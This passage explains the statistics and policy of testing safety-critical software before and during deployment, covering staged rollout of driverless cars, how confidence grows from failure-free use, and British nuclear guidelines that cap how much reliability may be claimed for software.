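A developer can also release a system in stages, starting with a few users and adding more as long as nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock recommend such pilot studies for driverless cars, along with rules that regulators plan to revise as evidence comes in. Under the formula for failure-free hours, a tester with no other information can extend a system's total use by about 5% with a 95% chance of no failure. After 45 such stages, use has grown tenfold, but the chance of getting that far without a failure is only 10%, the same as for a single tenfold increase.

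Deploying slowly therefore doesn't make an unchanged system less likely to fail over the same amount of use. It limits how many copies are running when the fault first appears and gives the developer time to repair it. This works well for failures that people notice and can correct. Early users bear more of the risk, which Strigini raises as an ethical question. He also finds that confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on how much confidence the developer could justify beforehand.

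The most dependable remedy may be to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that let no one assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from other mechanisms. A tester can support that figure with about 30,000 random demands. By 2011, however, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could begin service under a less stringent requirement, as an open political decision about how much risk is acceptable.
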